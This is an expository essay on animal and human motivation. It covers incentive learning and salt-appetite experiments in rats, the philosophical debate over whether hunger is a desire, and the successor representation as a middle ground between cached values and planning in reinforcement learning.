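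They give the example of a student choosing a career. Comparing all the lives she might lead would require an impossibly large search. They suggest that she first adopts the goal of becoming a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to it, such as studying for her exams.

Juechems and Summerfield say in one place that an agent with several goals tries to reduce its greatest distance from any of them, and in another that it decides according to its greatest need. These rules can conflict. In the worked example, the animal's greatest need is for water, so if it simply serves that need, it goes to the pond. But the pond leaves it 4 units short of energy, while the fruit leaves it at most 2 units short of anything. An animal that tries to minimize its largest remaining deficit therefore chooses the fruit.

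The proposal implies that a mixture of goods is often better than more of one good. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 4 units short of water. One unit of each reduces the sum of the squared shortfalls from 32 to 18, while two units of food reduce it only to 20. Juechems and Summerfield cite a 1958 experiment by Edward Wike and G. Barrientos, in which a cue associated with both food and water had more value than a cue associated with only one of them.

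They also describe a 2019 experiment in which Juechems and colleagues had volunteers fill a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Payment depended on the number of the less common animal, so ten lions and two elephants earned no more than two of each. The volunteers took account of both the number of animals on offer and the imbalance in the zoo, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex reflected how much each choice restored the balance. The experiment shows that people can keep track of two quantities and the gap between them. It is weaker evidence that people normally value things this way, because the payment rule rewarded balance.

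Birds that forage at dusk are harder for the distance formula to explain. Juechems and Summerfield treat the energy a bird needs to survive a cold night as a set point, and report that birds take risks to reach it. But if deviations are squared, an animal that is 6 units short of energy reduces its squared deviation by 27 with a guaranteed 3 units, and by an average of only 18 with an even chance of 6 units or nothing. The formula therefore favors the guaranteed meal, and moving the set point does not change that. Explaining the gamble also requires a threshold below which the bird dies, so that a guaranteed but insufficient meal does not help.

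A learner needs a set point only to generate its reward, so the set point need not be a represented goal. The learner can store values for the pond and the fruit without keeping any record of water. Keramati and Gutkin add that their theory is compatible with the view that a set point is just the level at which opposing processes in the body balance. In that case, nothing in the animal has to represent the set point.

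The law student, by contrast, has no bodily signal that shows how far she is from becoming a lawyer. To know that studying brings her closer, she has to know that exam results affect admission to law school, which is means-end reasoning. Juechems and Summerfield admit they do not know how people set such goals. If people chose goals for their reward, and reward were progress towards goals, the explanation would be circular. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that people do some things simply because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when full. Their proposal makes a good case that people represent some of their goals, but gives much less reason to think that a thirsty animal represents being hydrated.

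### Fruit behind a gate

Suppose the animal is again short of both energy and water, but the fruit is now behind a gate. Opening the gate takes a little effort, say 3 units, which reduces the net gain from the fruit to 39, but the fruit is still the best option. The animal has learned elsewhere that lifting a bar opens this kind of gate, but it found only bare ground behind that one.

An animal with a fixed response to fruit would walk up to the fence and stop. An animal with incentive values would also find the fruit attractive, but lifting the bar would have little stored value because it had never led to a reward. This animal might push at the fence, wander along it and eventually lift the bar by chance. Temporal-difference learning would then raise the value of lifting the bar, making the animal more likely to lift it next time.

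A planner could succeed on its first attempt by combining what it learned about the bar with what it can see behind the gate. It would need a world model and a way to value the fruit as an outcome, but it would not need to represent any further end, such as being hydrated. Spurrett can accept this, but the case shows that values for cues and actions are not enough unless the animal can also simulate what its actions would do.

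Moving steadily closer to a goal is not enough either. Juechems and Summerfield compare their proposal to a theory that honey bees find their way home by making what they see increasingly match a remembered view of the nest. An animal that always reduced its distance from the fruit in this way would get stuck if the bar were several metres along the fence, because it would have to move away from the fruit before it could get it.

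If the animal had earlier found food behind the first gate, lifting the bar would already have a high stored value. The animal might then succeed by lifting the bar without considering what was behind the new gate.

### A shared end or a shared need

A goal theorist can explain why the pond and the fruit substitute for each other by saying that both serve one represented end. In 2002 the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues developed an account of this kind for people, called *goal systems theory*. They describe a person's goals and means as a network in which a goal can be linked to several means, and a means to several goals. Someone who wants to get fit may go running when the gym is closed, because both are linked to that goal. Similarly, an animal with the goal of getting water might turn to the fruit when a predator blocked its way to the pond. Once it had drunk enough,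 it would lose interest in both.

A value theorist can explain the same behaviour without supposing that the animal represents a goal that both the pond and the fruit serve. On this account, thirst is a common cause that raises the value of each separately. Danger on the way to the pond lowers only the pond's value, and both values fall once the animal has drunk enough.

The goal theorist's explanation requires a fairly abstract goal, whereas rats in devaluation experiments appear to represent particular outcomes, such as sucrose. If the thirsty animal's only goal was to drink at the pond, it would have no reason to turn to the fruit when it couldn't reach the pond. On this account, it must therefore represent a more general goal, such as getting water. Alternatively, thirst might raise the value of several represented outcomes, but this is the value theorist's explanation applied to outcomes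 instead of cues.

Goal systems theory makes the more distinctive prediction that people will judge a means less effective for one goal when they think of it as serving other goals as well. Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Kruglanski found this effect in 2007. The distance formula does not predict it, because in the worked example the water in the fruit is worth 32 whether or not the fruit also contains energy. But the experiments concerned people's judgements, and an animal need not have the same bias.

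The two accounts differ more clearly over an untried satisfier. Suppose a thirsty animal finds a melon, a fruit it has never eaten. An animal that has only stored values has none for the melon, although the value of similar fruit might carry over. An animal with the goal of getting water can choose the melon, but only if it knows that melons contain water, perhaps because it has seen one drip. Taste and smell complicate the comparison, because they might let an animal estimate how much water the melon provides and value it immediately. That animal would value the melon for what it provides, but would not have to represent hydration as a goal.

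The other case that can distinguish the two accounts is a new route to a familiar satisfier, as long as the satisfier is out of sight and cannot attract the animal directly. Suppose the usual path to the pond is closed, and the only detour is one the animal has never taken to the pond. An animal that knows where the detour leads can take it at once, while an animal with only stored values has to discover that it works.

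Spurrett's argument that one need can have several satisfiers refutes the claim that a fixed response is good enough when the signal of need is accurate. It does not show that animals rely on incentive values rather than represented goals, since either could lead an animal to choose the fruit when the fruit was best. He supports the claim that incentive values come first with a separate argument about what a theory of desire should explain.

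## Experiments in which an animal's needs change

An animal that has eaten juicy fruit only when hungry may not know that the fruit also relieves thirst. Until it learns this, a planner cannot treat the fruit as a substitute for the pond. Psychologists have studied this problem by training rats in one bodily state and testing them in another. In most results, responses to cues adjust to a new need faster than goal-directed actions do, although one might expect the reverse.

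### Incentive learning

In 1988 Dickinson and G. R. Dawson reported experiments in which hungry rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one of which earned food pellets and the other a sucrose solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain, so the rats had to rely on what they had already learned. The rats performed the two actions about equally often, even though their thirst seemed to give them a good reason to prefer the one that had earned liquid.

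Before training, other rats had sessions in which they received pellets and sucrose from time to time, with no lever or chain present. Rats that were hungry in those sessions later behaved like the first rats. Rats that had drunk the sucrose while thirsty later performed the sucrose action much more than the pellet action. Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*, which is learning what something is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

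The lever and chain were absent when these rats drank sucrose while thirsty, so the drinking could not have strengthened either action. To benefit from that experience, a rat had to combine two things it learned at different times: that sucrose is good when the rat is thirsty, and that a particular action brings sucrose. Cached values for actions cannot explain this. The result also counts against Sterelny's suggestion that rats learn responses that depend on whether a certain drive is present. All the rats learned the actions while hungry and took the test while thirsty, so responses of that kind should have been the same in every group.

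Rats are just as slow to adjust when their hunger changes. Burton and Balleine report that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry do not immediately press less when they are full, and that rats trained while full do not immediately press more when they are hungry. Both groups adjust only after they have eaten that food in the new state. Experimenters have found the same requirement when the reward is warmth or sex, and when a drug changes how much a rat values the outcome.

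Illness works in a similar way. *Preference vs Aversion*, a set of lecture slides on the philosophy of behavioural science, describes an experiment that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991. Rats that had learned to press a lever for sucrose received an injection that made them ill. For half of them, the illness came too late to put them off the sucrose. The experimenters then gave some rats in each half another taste of sucrose and the others only water. When the rats could press the lever again, without reward, only those that had become ill straight away and then tasted the sucrose again pressed less. Adams and Dickinson had paired their pellets with illness several times, so their rats could taste the pellets again after first becoming ill. That may be why the earlier experiments did not reveal that tasting the food again mattered.

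Dickinson had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the melons on the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth.

According to the slides, an animal with two separate sources of motivation could often work for things it would then refuse. Hunger and disgust control some of its behavior, learned preferences control the rest, and something has to keep the two consistent. Incentive learning plausibly does this, because an animal that eats what it has worked for can correct its preference as it eats.

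Some rats adjust without any special experience. Shipley and Colwill found in 1996 that thirsty rats favoured the sucrose action at once, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result with a weaker sucrose solution. They suggest that weak sucrose tastes much like water, which the rats had drunk while thirsty all their lives. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an animal may always have learned something relevant before the experiment began.

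### The salt experiments

Salt produces a very different result. In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, a metal lever came out of the wall as a sound played. Eight seconds later the lever went back in, and a device squirted intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. Pressing the lever had no effect, so it was only a cue. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. One rat stayed against the opposite wall.

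The experimenters then gave the rats two drugs that bring on the state of severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next came out, without any salt water, the rats went to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. Water that salty had always tasted disgusting to them, so past reward could not have given the lever a positive value. They changed their behaviour before consuming any salt in the new state, whereas Dickinson and Dawson's rats had needed to drink sucrose while thirsty before changing theirs.

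An older experiment seemed to show that actions can change just as quickly. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf trained thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink, which for some was salt water. The experimenters later gave the rats a strong appetite for salt and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered anything. The rats that had earned salt water pressed more than the others. They had needed only the water during training, yet they seemed to remember how to get salt once they needed it.

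Dickinson and Nicholas showed in 1983 that this behaviour need not depend on knowing what the lever does. For one group of rats, pressing the lever brought salt water, and plain water came free in the same box. For the other group, this was reversed. When the rats were short of salt, both groups pressed equally often. How much they pressed depended on their need for salt and on how much salt water they had drunk in the box, whether or not the lever had produced it. It seems that being in a place where they had tasted salt excited the rats, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing for an excited rat to do.

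### A factor for the state of the body

In 2009 Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues proposed a model of how a cue's value could change so quickly. Ordinary temporal-difference learning changes a cue's value only through experience. In the new model, the state of the body also changes the value at the moment when the animal meets the cue:

*Ṽ* = *r̃*(*r*, κ) + γ*V*

Here *Ṽ* is the cue's current motivational value, *r* is the reward the animal has learned to expect, *V* is the stored value of the next situation, and γ is the discount factor. The new term κ is a positive number that represents the current state of the body and of the brain's motivational systems. The function *r̃* adjusts *r* according to κ and leaves it unchanged when κ is 1.

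In the simplest version, *r̃* is κ × *r*. If a cue for food has an expected reward of 5, hunger might double it to 10 and a full stomach might halve it to 2.5. But multiplication cannot explain the salt experiment. If the expected reward is −5, doubling it gives −10, and the cue becomes more repulsive. The model therefore has a second version for such cases:

*r̃* = *r* + log κ

If salt deprivation raises log κ from 0 to 8, the adjusted reward rises from −5 to 3 and the cue becomes attractive.

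For the model to work, κ must depend on which outcome the cue predicts. Salt deprivation should make a cue for salt more attractive without doing the same for every other cue. Suppose an animal has stored a value of −5 for both a cue that predicts salt and a cue that predicts a bitter taste. Because the values are equal, they cannot determine which cue should become attractive. The animal also needs a record that the first cue predicts salt, and some mechanism, probably innate, that makes the taste of salt appealing when the body is short of it.

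A cached value alone would therefore not explain the result. Peter Dayan and Berridge argued in 2014 that predictions based on cues can involve their own form of model-based evaluation. This may require little knowledge, since the rat must somehow connect the lever with salt but need not know what any of its own actions would bring about. So the salt experiment is good evidence that rats have information about outcomes, but it does not show means-end reasoning.

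### Explaining the contrast

Burton and Balleine think that cues and actions get their values in different ways. On their account, a cue for food forms a direct link with the motivational systems that hunger and thirst control, so a change in need affects the cue's value immediately. The value of an action's outcome comes instead from the animal's emotional response to consuming it, so the animal must consume it again under the new need before its value can change.

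To support this account, they cite experiments in which hungry rats learned that a cue predicted a nutritious liquid. When the rats later became thirsty, the cue made them work harder, even before they had drunk the liquid while thirsty. The change from hunger to thirst was the same as in Dickinson and Dawson's experiment. The main difference is that these rats had learned about a cue.

The same evidence makes it less likely that the contrast arises because salt is special. Salt may well be special in some respects, since a shortage can kill an animal before it finds the remedy by trial and error. An innate appetite would explain why Robinson and Berridge's rats wanted salt the first time they needed it, but not why the effects of cues for other liquids also change with need. And when Dickinson and Nicholas used salt, the fact that the lever in particular had produced it still did not make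 their rats press more.

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the neuroscience of motivation, argues that the delay before the outcome matters. In the salt experiment, the salt water arrived just as the lever went back into the wall. Dickinson and Dawson's rats had to press the lever or pull the chain, walk to a tray and open a flap before they could eat or drink.

According to Byrnes, the parts of the brain that learn estimate how good a thought or plan is overall. They also make many narrower predictions about the body, such as whether the animal is about to taste salt. These predictions go to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also receive signals about what the body needs. One such circuit might make a rat eager whenever it is short of salt and expects to taste some.

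The cue in the salt experiment would then produce the same prediction before and after the drugs, but the innate circuit would respond to it differently, so the rat would not have to learn anything new. Byrnes thinks the narrow predictions fade quickly when a delay or distraction comes before the outcome. A thirsty rat that thinks of pressing a lever may know that sucrose will follow, but the circuit that responds to thirst does not receive a strong enough prediction of a drink. The general estimate extends further ahead, but the rat learns it from experience, and a rat that has never drunk sucrose while thirsty has not learned that this would be good.

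Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a 1992 incentive-learning study by Balleine. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to the food tray. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. Both actions lead to food, but opening the flap comes right before eating. The rats might have smelled food behind the flap, but a 1995 study examined the effect more systematically and again found that incentive learning made less difference to actions close to the outcome than to more distant ones.

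This evidence is not decisive, because the tray is also a cue for food. Burton and Balleine could say that a hungry rat opens the flap because the tray attracts it, not because it knows what opening the flap does. Byrnes has also qualified his own theory. After gagging on watermelon, a person might feel queasy at the thought of going to buy some, so some predictions about the body, at least in humans, must extend further than he first proposed. He is not certain that the salt experiment depends on innate circuits, because the rats may have eaten slightly salty food while slightly short of salt earlier in their lives and generalised from that experience.

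Experimenters could separate the three explanations by varying the outcome, the delay and the kind of learning independently. The table shows whether a rat should adjust on its first test in a new state, before it has consumed the outcome in that state.

| What the rat learned | If cues and actions get their values differently | If salt is special | If delay is what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue comes just before sucrose | Yes | No | Yes |
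| A cue comes well before salt, with distractions in between | Yes | Yes | Weakly or not at all |
| An action puts salt water straight into the mouth | No | Yes | Yes |
| An action gives access to sucrose a short walk away | No | No | No |

The experiments with cues for a nutritious liquid resemble the first row, and Dickinson and Dawson's experiment is an example of the last row. The middle two rows would be the most useful. To test whether an action depends on the need for salt, the experimenters should give the rat a second action that brings plain water equally fast. If the rat was merely excited by a place where it had tasted salt, it would perform both actions more often. The experimenters would also have to control the rats' diet from birth to make sure they had never needed salt before.

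These explanations are partly compatible, since delay might matter more for some needs than others. On any of them, an animal that had eaten fruit only when hungry might, the first time it was thirsty, be drawn to fruit it could see, at least if the fruit's appearance or smell suggested liquid. But it might not set out for a fruit tree it remembered on the other side of a hill. Quick adjustment to a new need is therefore poor evidence of means-end reasoning. Burton and Balleine add that habits also respond directly to changes in an animal's motivational state. The actions that most clearly depend on knowledge of an outcome are those that don't adjust until the animal has learned the outcome's new value.

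### Whether hunger is a desire

These results bear on a dispute about whether hunger represents a goal. A hungry rat that knows how to get a certain food may not work for it until it has eaten that food while hungry, which suggests that hunger is not simply a desire for food.

Patrick Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, uses incentive learning to distinguish desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, by how they influence action. If a rat desires sucrose and knows that a lever brings sucrose, then a stronger desire for sucrose should make it press more. A change in hunger or thirst does not have this direct effect. The philosopher Mohan Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023), describes Butlin as holding that hunger changes what the animal finds rewarding, and that it is not a desire because it affects action less directly than a desire would.

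The thirsty rats may have desired water but not realised that the sucrose solution would also relieve their thirst, just as a person who wants a drink may ignore an unlabelled bottle because they do not know what is in it. This explanation is fairly convincing for the thirsty rats, but less so for the rats that kept pressing for food when they were full. Current hunger could not have motivated them, so presumably the value they had learned to give that food did. Butlin therefore has good evidence that hunger and the desire for a particular food can occur separately, but hunger may still be a desire too, perhaps with a more general object.

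Matthen argues that hunger is an *underived* desire to eat, meaning that it is not reached by reasoning from a more general desire. He defines a desire for an outcome as a state that represents the outcome and, just by occurring, gives the subject a reason to bring it about. Other considerations can outweigh that reason. Since most animals cannot reason, he takes motivation to play the corresponding role in them.

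Matthen bases part of his argument on everyday experience. Suppose someone has had only coffee since the morning and is hungry by one o'clock. They would ordinarily eat, without having to think about their health or energy. But if they were absorbed in a difficult paper, they might not notice their hunger and so might not eat. If they were due at an examination, they would notice it but decide to wait. Matthen concludes that hunger normally influences action through choice. If hungry people ate out of compulsion or habit, it would not matter whether they noticed their hunger.

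He also denies that hunger is a sensation or a wish to end one. People often want to eat at their usual mealtime without feeling any pangs. Someone who knew that eating would never end their hunger would still be just as motivated to eat.

Matthen also argues from homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps its variables near their set points. The body can sweat or shiver automatically, but it cannot feed itself that way. An animal that moves around has to choose between foraging and its other activities, and Matthen says that choice requires desire. He compares this with Spurrett's claim that preferences make action selection efficient, but thinks that choice between basic alternatives such as eating and sleeping is mandatory, not just more efficient. Desire also helps the animal learn where to forage, because eating when hungry rewards whatever it did to get the food.

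Matthen argues that appetite follows an innate strategy with many triggers, and that a direct urge to eat carries out this strategy better than a signal of low energy combined with a standing desire to stay healthy, though the latter might seem simpler. On this view, hunger does not signal any single fact. People become hungry at certain times of day, when they smell good food, when they are in company, and when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that their last meal was small. Eating and drinking also have to stop before the body has fully recovered.

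The claim that choice requires desire is the weakest part of this argument, because a fixed ranking of drives can determine whether an animal eats or sleeps, even if it does so badly. The point about triggers is stronger, but it does not favour Matthen's view over Butlin's, because a signal that only made food more rewarding could respond to the same triggers.

Incentive learning creates a further difficulty for Matthen. He says that a hungry dog eats from its bowl without needing any other motive, which fits what Balleine's hungry rats did at the food tray but not what they did at the lever. The lever result matters because Matthen's argument about homeostasis relies on foraging, and much of foraging consists of learned actions performed some distance from the food. Burton and Balleine also report that food-deprived rat pups looked for food only if they had previously eaten while deprived,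 and that the same was true of water. Matthen could say that the inexperienced pups wanted to eat but did not know what to look for. In that case, the desire would have little influence on their foraging until they had learned more.

Matthen says that his disagreement with Butlin and with Timothy Schroeder, another philosopher of desire, is about what it means for a desire to be derived. Matthen thinks the subject must derive it by reasoning. This answers Schroeder better than it answers Butlin. Schroeder regards hunger as a temporary desire that comes from a standing desire to keep the body's energy at its set point. Butlin denies that hunger is a desire of any kind, so a different account of derivation does not answer him.

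Matthen also objects that Schroeder's view implies that the reward is the return to the set point and not the food itself, although food clearly rewards both rats and people. But the effects of food after it is swallowed can be rewarding too. Miller and Kessen's rats learned to work for milk that went straight to the stomach, and Burton and Balleine report that rats come to prefer a flavour if it accompanies nutrients that bypass the mouth.

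Some of the disagreement between Matthen and Butlin is about the word "desire". Under Matthen's second definition, when an animal has an underived desire, reaching the desired outcome rewards the action that led to it, and the animal learns to repeat that action when it is in the same state. Butlin gives hunger a similar role. They disagree more substantially about whether hunger can directly motivate an action that the animal knows will bring food. The experiments suggest that it often cannot, at least in rats and for actions some way removed from eating.

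### What selects a behaviour and what satisfies it

Even if hunger is a desire in some sense, it may not involve a represented goal. Isaac Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, argues that a goal must both guide the selection of behaviour and determine when the behaviour has succeeded. The agent must act as it does because it has information that the action will bring the goal closer, and it must normally stop once it registers that the goal has been reached. Someone who wants a cold beer goes to the refrigerator if they know there is beer in it and looks elsewhere if there is none. Once they have drunk the beer, they have no further reason to look.

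Wiegman says a thermostat does not have a goal in this sense. It turns the heater off when the room is warm enough, but it has no information that turning the heater on will warm the room. The designer built it on that assumption. Wiegman thinks some emotions and appetites resemble the thermostat, in that one part of the system selects behaviour and another determines when the behaviour should stop, but no single representation does both.

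His main example is anger. In 2000 William Pedersen and colleagues annoyed half of their volunteers with difficult anagrams, jarring music and irritable interruptions. Later, an assistant made reading mistakes with half of the volunteers and politely told them they had performed below average. Only volunteers who had experienced both the annoyance and the assistant's mistakes gave her a harsh evaluation, which they believed could affect her chances of an internship.

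On Wiegman's account, anger prepares people to act against whoever seems to be in their way. Its evolved purpose may be to make others treat the angry person with more consideration, and an apology from the irritating experimenter might have satisfied these volunteers. A bad evaluation of the assistant would not have got them more consideration. The standard by which they chose their behaviour was therefore different from the condition that would have ended their anger.

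A critic could say that the angry people in these experiments had the goal of acting against someone. They used whatever means they had, including bad evaluations, unpleasant noises and helpings of hot sauce, so they must have had some idea of what would hurt. Wiegman answers that acting against someone is at most a sub-goal. Someone out for a walk guides each foot to a particular place, but putting it there is not the purpose of the walk, and even a person wandering aimlessly guides their feet this way. This seems right about the overall purpose of anger. But a sub-goal still represents an outcome and guides behaviour towards it, so the argument does not show that angry people act without any represented goals.

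Wiegman mentions appetites but says much less about them. Thirst seems to fit his model fairly well, because it makes an animal look for something to drink, and signals from the mouth, throat and gut help end the search. In a more extreme example, a need for salt made Robinson and Berridge's rats gnaw a metal lever, which could not satisfy that need.

An agent can nevertheless acquire a goal by learning how its behaviour relates to what would satisfy the agent. Wiegman suggests that angry people can do this by recognising what they feel driven to do and learning from experience what will appease their anger. Incentive learning may work similarly for thirst. A rat that has never drunk sucrose while thirsty may know which action brings sucrose, but it has not learned that sucrose is worth having when it is thirsty. Once it has learned this, it can use what it knows about the action to get something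 that relieves its thirst. The goal it has acquired is sucrose, and it need not also represent the state of no longer being thirsty.

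## Stored predictions that follow a changed goal without planning

A thirsty rat that has learned what sucrose is worth still has to connect that worth with the lever. A planner makes the connection by working out what the lever leads to each time it chooses, while a cached value contains no connection to sucrose. Some learning systems fall between the two. They store predictions about what follows what and combine them with each outcome's current worth, so they can adjust at once when that worth changes, without working through the steps of a plan.

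### The successor representation

Peter Dayan proposed the best-known system of this kind, the *successor representation*, in 1993. For each state, such as a room in a building, the agent stores how often it expects to be in every state from then on. To value a state, it multiplies each of these numbers by the current worth of the state concerned and adds up the results:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) × *R*(*s*′)

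Here *V*(*s*) is the value of state *s*, and *R*(*s*′) is the current worth of state *s*′. *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of visits to *s*′ that the agent expects if it starts in *s* and behaves as it usually does. The starting state counts as one visit, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later ones. If γ is 0.9, a room that the agent always reaches after two steps counts as 0.81 of a visit.

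*Reward Bases*, a paper on learning about several types of reward, derives this formula from the ordinary definition of value. For all states together, value is the reward now, plus the discounted reward expected after one step, after two steps, and so on:

*V* = *R* + γ*TR* + γ²*T*²*R* + …

*T* contains the probability of each single step. Taking *R* outside a bracket gives

*V* = (*I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …)*R*

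where *I* counts the starting state. The bracket is *M*. Since it contains no rewards, the agent can learn it before it knows what anything is worth.

The learning rule resembles the one for cached values. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it updates its whole row of predictions for *s*:

*M*(*s*, ·) ← *M*(*s*, ·) + α[**1**ₛ + γ*M*(*s*′, ·) − *M*(*s*, ·)]

The dot stands for every state in turn, α is the learning rate, and **1**ₛ is a row with a 1 for *s* and zeros elsewhere. The square brackets contain the error in predicting which states come next, whereas cached values are learned from the error in predicting reward.

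Suppose an agent walks repeatedly from room 1 through room 3 to room 5. It starts out predicting only the room it is in and does not discount, and its learning rate α is 0.5. After one trip, *M*(3, 5) is 0.5 and *M*(1, 5) is still 0. After three trips they are 0.875 and 0.5, and with more trips both approach 1. The prediction of room 5 spreads backwards along the route, just as cached values do.

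The agent needs a lot of memory for this, because the number of predictions is the square of the number of states. Six rooms require 36 numbers, and a maze with 100 positions requires 10,000. But the agent can then value a state with a single sum, however many steps the route has.

### A change of worth and a change of route

Suppose room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which is worth 10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which is worth 1. The other rooms are worth nothing. Once the agent has learned its predictions, it expects to visit rooms 1, 3 and 5 once each if it starts in room 1, so starting in room 1 has a value of 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. Starting in room 2 has a value of 1. Given the choice, the agent starts in room 1, and so would a planner or an agent with cached values.

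Room 5 then becomes worthless, and the agent discovers this on a trip that starts in room 3 and doesn't pass through room 1. An agent with stored predictions replaces the 10 in its sum with 0, which makes room 1 worth 0 and room 2 worth 1, so it chooses room 2 the next time it picks between them. An agent with cached values has lowered its value for room 3, but its value for room 1 stays at 10 until it makes another trip from there.

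Now suppose that room 5 is still worth 10, but room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. The agent learns this by starting in rooms 3 and 4. It corrects its predictions for those two rooms, but the learning rule changes a room's row only when the agent leaves that room. The agent therefore still predicts that room 1 leads to rooms 3 and 5, so it chooses room 1 and gets 1 instead of 10. A planner combines the step from room 1 to room 3 with the new step from room 3 to room 6, and chooses room 2.

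| Agent | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after room 5 becomes worthless | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the routes change |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10 and 1 (wrong choice) | 10 and 1 (wrong choice) |
| Stored predictions | 0 and 1 (right choice) | 10 and 1 (wrong choice) |
| Planner | 0 and 1 (right choice) | 1 and 10 (right choice) |

Stored predictions can also fail when only a reward changes, because they depend on what the agent usually does. Suppose the original routes are back in place and room 4 has a second door, to room 7. Room 7 has always been empty, so the agent has always gone from room 4 to room 6. If someone now puts the agent in room 7 and it finds a reward worth 20, its predictions for room 2 still include room 6 and leave out room 7, so it keeps choosing room 1. A planner would work out that it could now take the door to room 7. Researchers call this test *policy revaluation*,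 because the new reward changes what the agent should do along the way.

### People's choices after each change

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people on changes like these. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 games. Each game began with two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. The players then saw the sequences again, starting from the second picture. In eight games the two rewards had changed places, in another eight each second picture now led to the other sequence's third picture, and in four nothing had changed. Finally, the players rated which of the two opening pictures they preferred, having seen neither since the change.

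Swapping the rewards has the same effect on the value of the opening pictures as swapping the routes. A planner should do equally well after either swap, while an agent with stored predictions should adjust only to the reward swap. Yet according to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers have traditionally treated success after either one as a sign of model-based learning.

People adjusted their ratings more after a change of reward than after a change of route (*t*(57) = 2.89, *P* < 0.01), so they were not simply planning. They also adjusted more after a change of route than when nothing had changed (*t*(57) = 9.05, *P* < 0.001), so they did not rely on stored predictions alone. Their answers were slower after a change of route than after a change of reward, perhaps because they sometimes planned when their stored predictions were out of date.

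People might also find new routes harder to learn than new rewards. The second experiment tested this by adding a policy revaluation game, in which players had to learn only about a reward but stored predictions should still fail. The analysis included 88 players, who guided a figure through the rooms of a castle while the experimenters recorded whether they changed their opening move. The odds of changing it were about 2.2 times as high after the simple change of reward as after the change of route, and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. The results for the route change and policy revaluation did not differ reliably (*P* = 0.58). Difficulty in learning new routes would not explain why players also had trouble with policy revaluation.

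Many players still succeeded at the harder games. Even after a change of route, the odds that players changed their opening move were about ten times those in a control game where the original move was still best. Momennejad and colleagues explain this with a model that averages the results of planning and stored predictions. The model fits well, but this is only weak support because it has two adjustable parameters and, in the first experiment, had to match the average scores from three conditions, one of which every model predicts to be zero. The difference between the conditions is better evidence for stored predictions than the model's fit.

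People may not need to plan at the moment of choice to partly succeed after a route changes. They could have gone over the old steps in their minds before the test and updated their predictions then. A learner can also track how its predictions vary together. If rooms 1 and 3 have always led to the same place, a learner that finds room 3 no longer leads to room 5 has some evidence that room 1 doesn't either. It would then partly correct its prediction for room 1 without tracing the route.

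Other evidence favours planning. In an earlier experiment by Dylan Simon and Nathaniel Daw, people moved through a maze whose layout kept changing, and a planning model fitted their choices better than a model that used stored predictions. People may plan more when routes change often, because stored predictions then go out of date quickly.

### Which tests stored predictions pass

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated several kinds of learner in mazes with 100 positions to find out which tests can detect planning. They ran each simulation 500 times. In the first test, a learner explored for 25,000 steps, then discovered a reward when it was placed directly on it 20 times. It passed if it immediately preferred the shortest path from the entrance. Blodgett's rats passed a test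 much like this.

In the detour test, a barrier blocked the usual path. The learner encountered the barrier 40 times, always starting right beside it, and then had to choose a path from the entrance. The remaining test was policy revaluation.

| Learner | New reward | Detour | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values, looking one step ahead | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stored predictions | Passes | Fails | Fails |
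| Predictions recomputed from single steps | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stored predictions with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Cached values with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The learner in the third row stores single steps and combines them when it has to choose, so its predictions take the barrier into account. But it computes those predictions as if it will make the same choices along the way as before, so it fails policy revaluation. Russek and colleagues found no settings of the learning rate or other parameters that allowed a learner to pass a test that the table marks it as failing.

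*Replay* means using the time between decisions to learn again from remembered steps. In the six-room building, replaying the step from room 1 to room 3 after the routes had changed would correct the prediction for room 1. With 10,000 replayed steps, a learner with stored predictions behaved just like a planner in the policy test. With too little replay, it could still adjust to a new reward but failed the other two tests, whereas a learner with cached values failed all three.

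Even cached values can follow a changed goal if the agent remembers individual steps and has time to replay them. A test for planning therefore has to limit replay, for example by giving people a distracting task during the break. When experimenters suppressed electrical signs of replay in the rat hippocampus during rest, the rats learned mazes more slowly, but either kind of learner that uses replay would have slowed down.

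In an ordinary devaluation experiment, a rat needs only a stored prediction. Because there is one step between the lever and the sucrose, that prediction contains the same information as the planner's transition function. The two differ only when the route has at least one intermediate step and something changes along the way.

Detour experiments should be more informative, but the evidence from animals is weaker than it may seem. Russek and colleagues call the original results of Tolman and Honzik "quite mixed". In several other studies, animals chose the shortest remaining route after a barrier appeared, but they had walked to the barrier from the start of the maze, so they could have updated their predictions for each place along the way. A stricter experiment would place the animal beside the barrier, let it learn that the path was closed, and then test it from the start.

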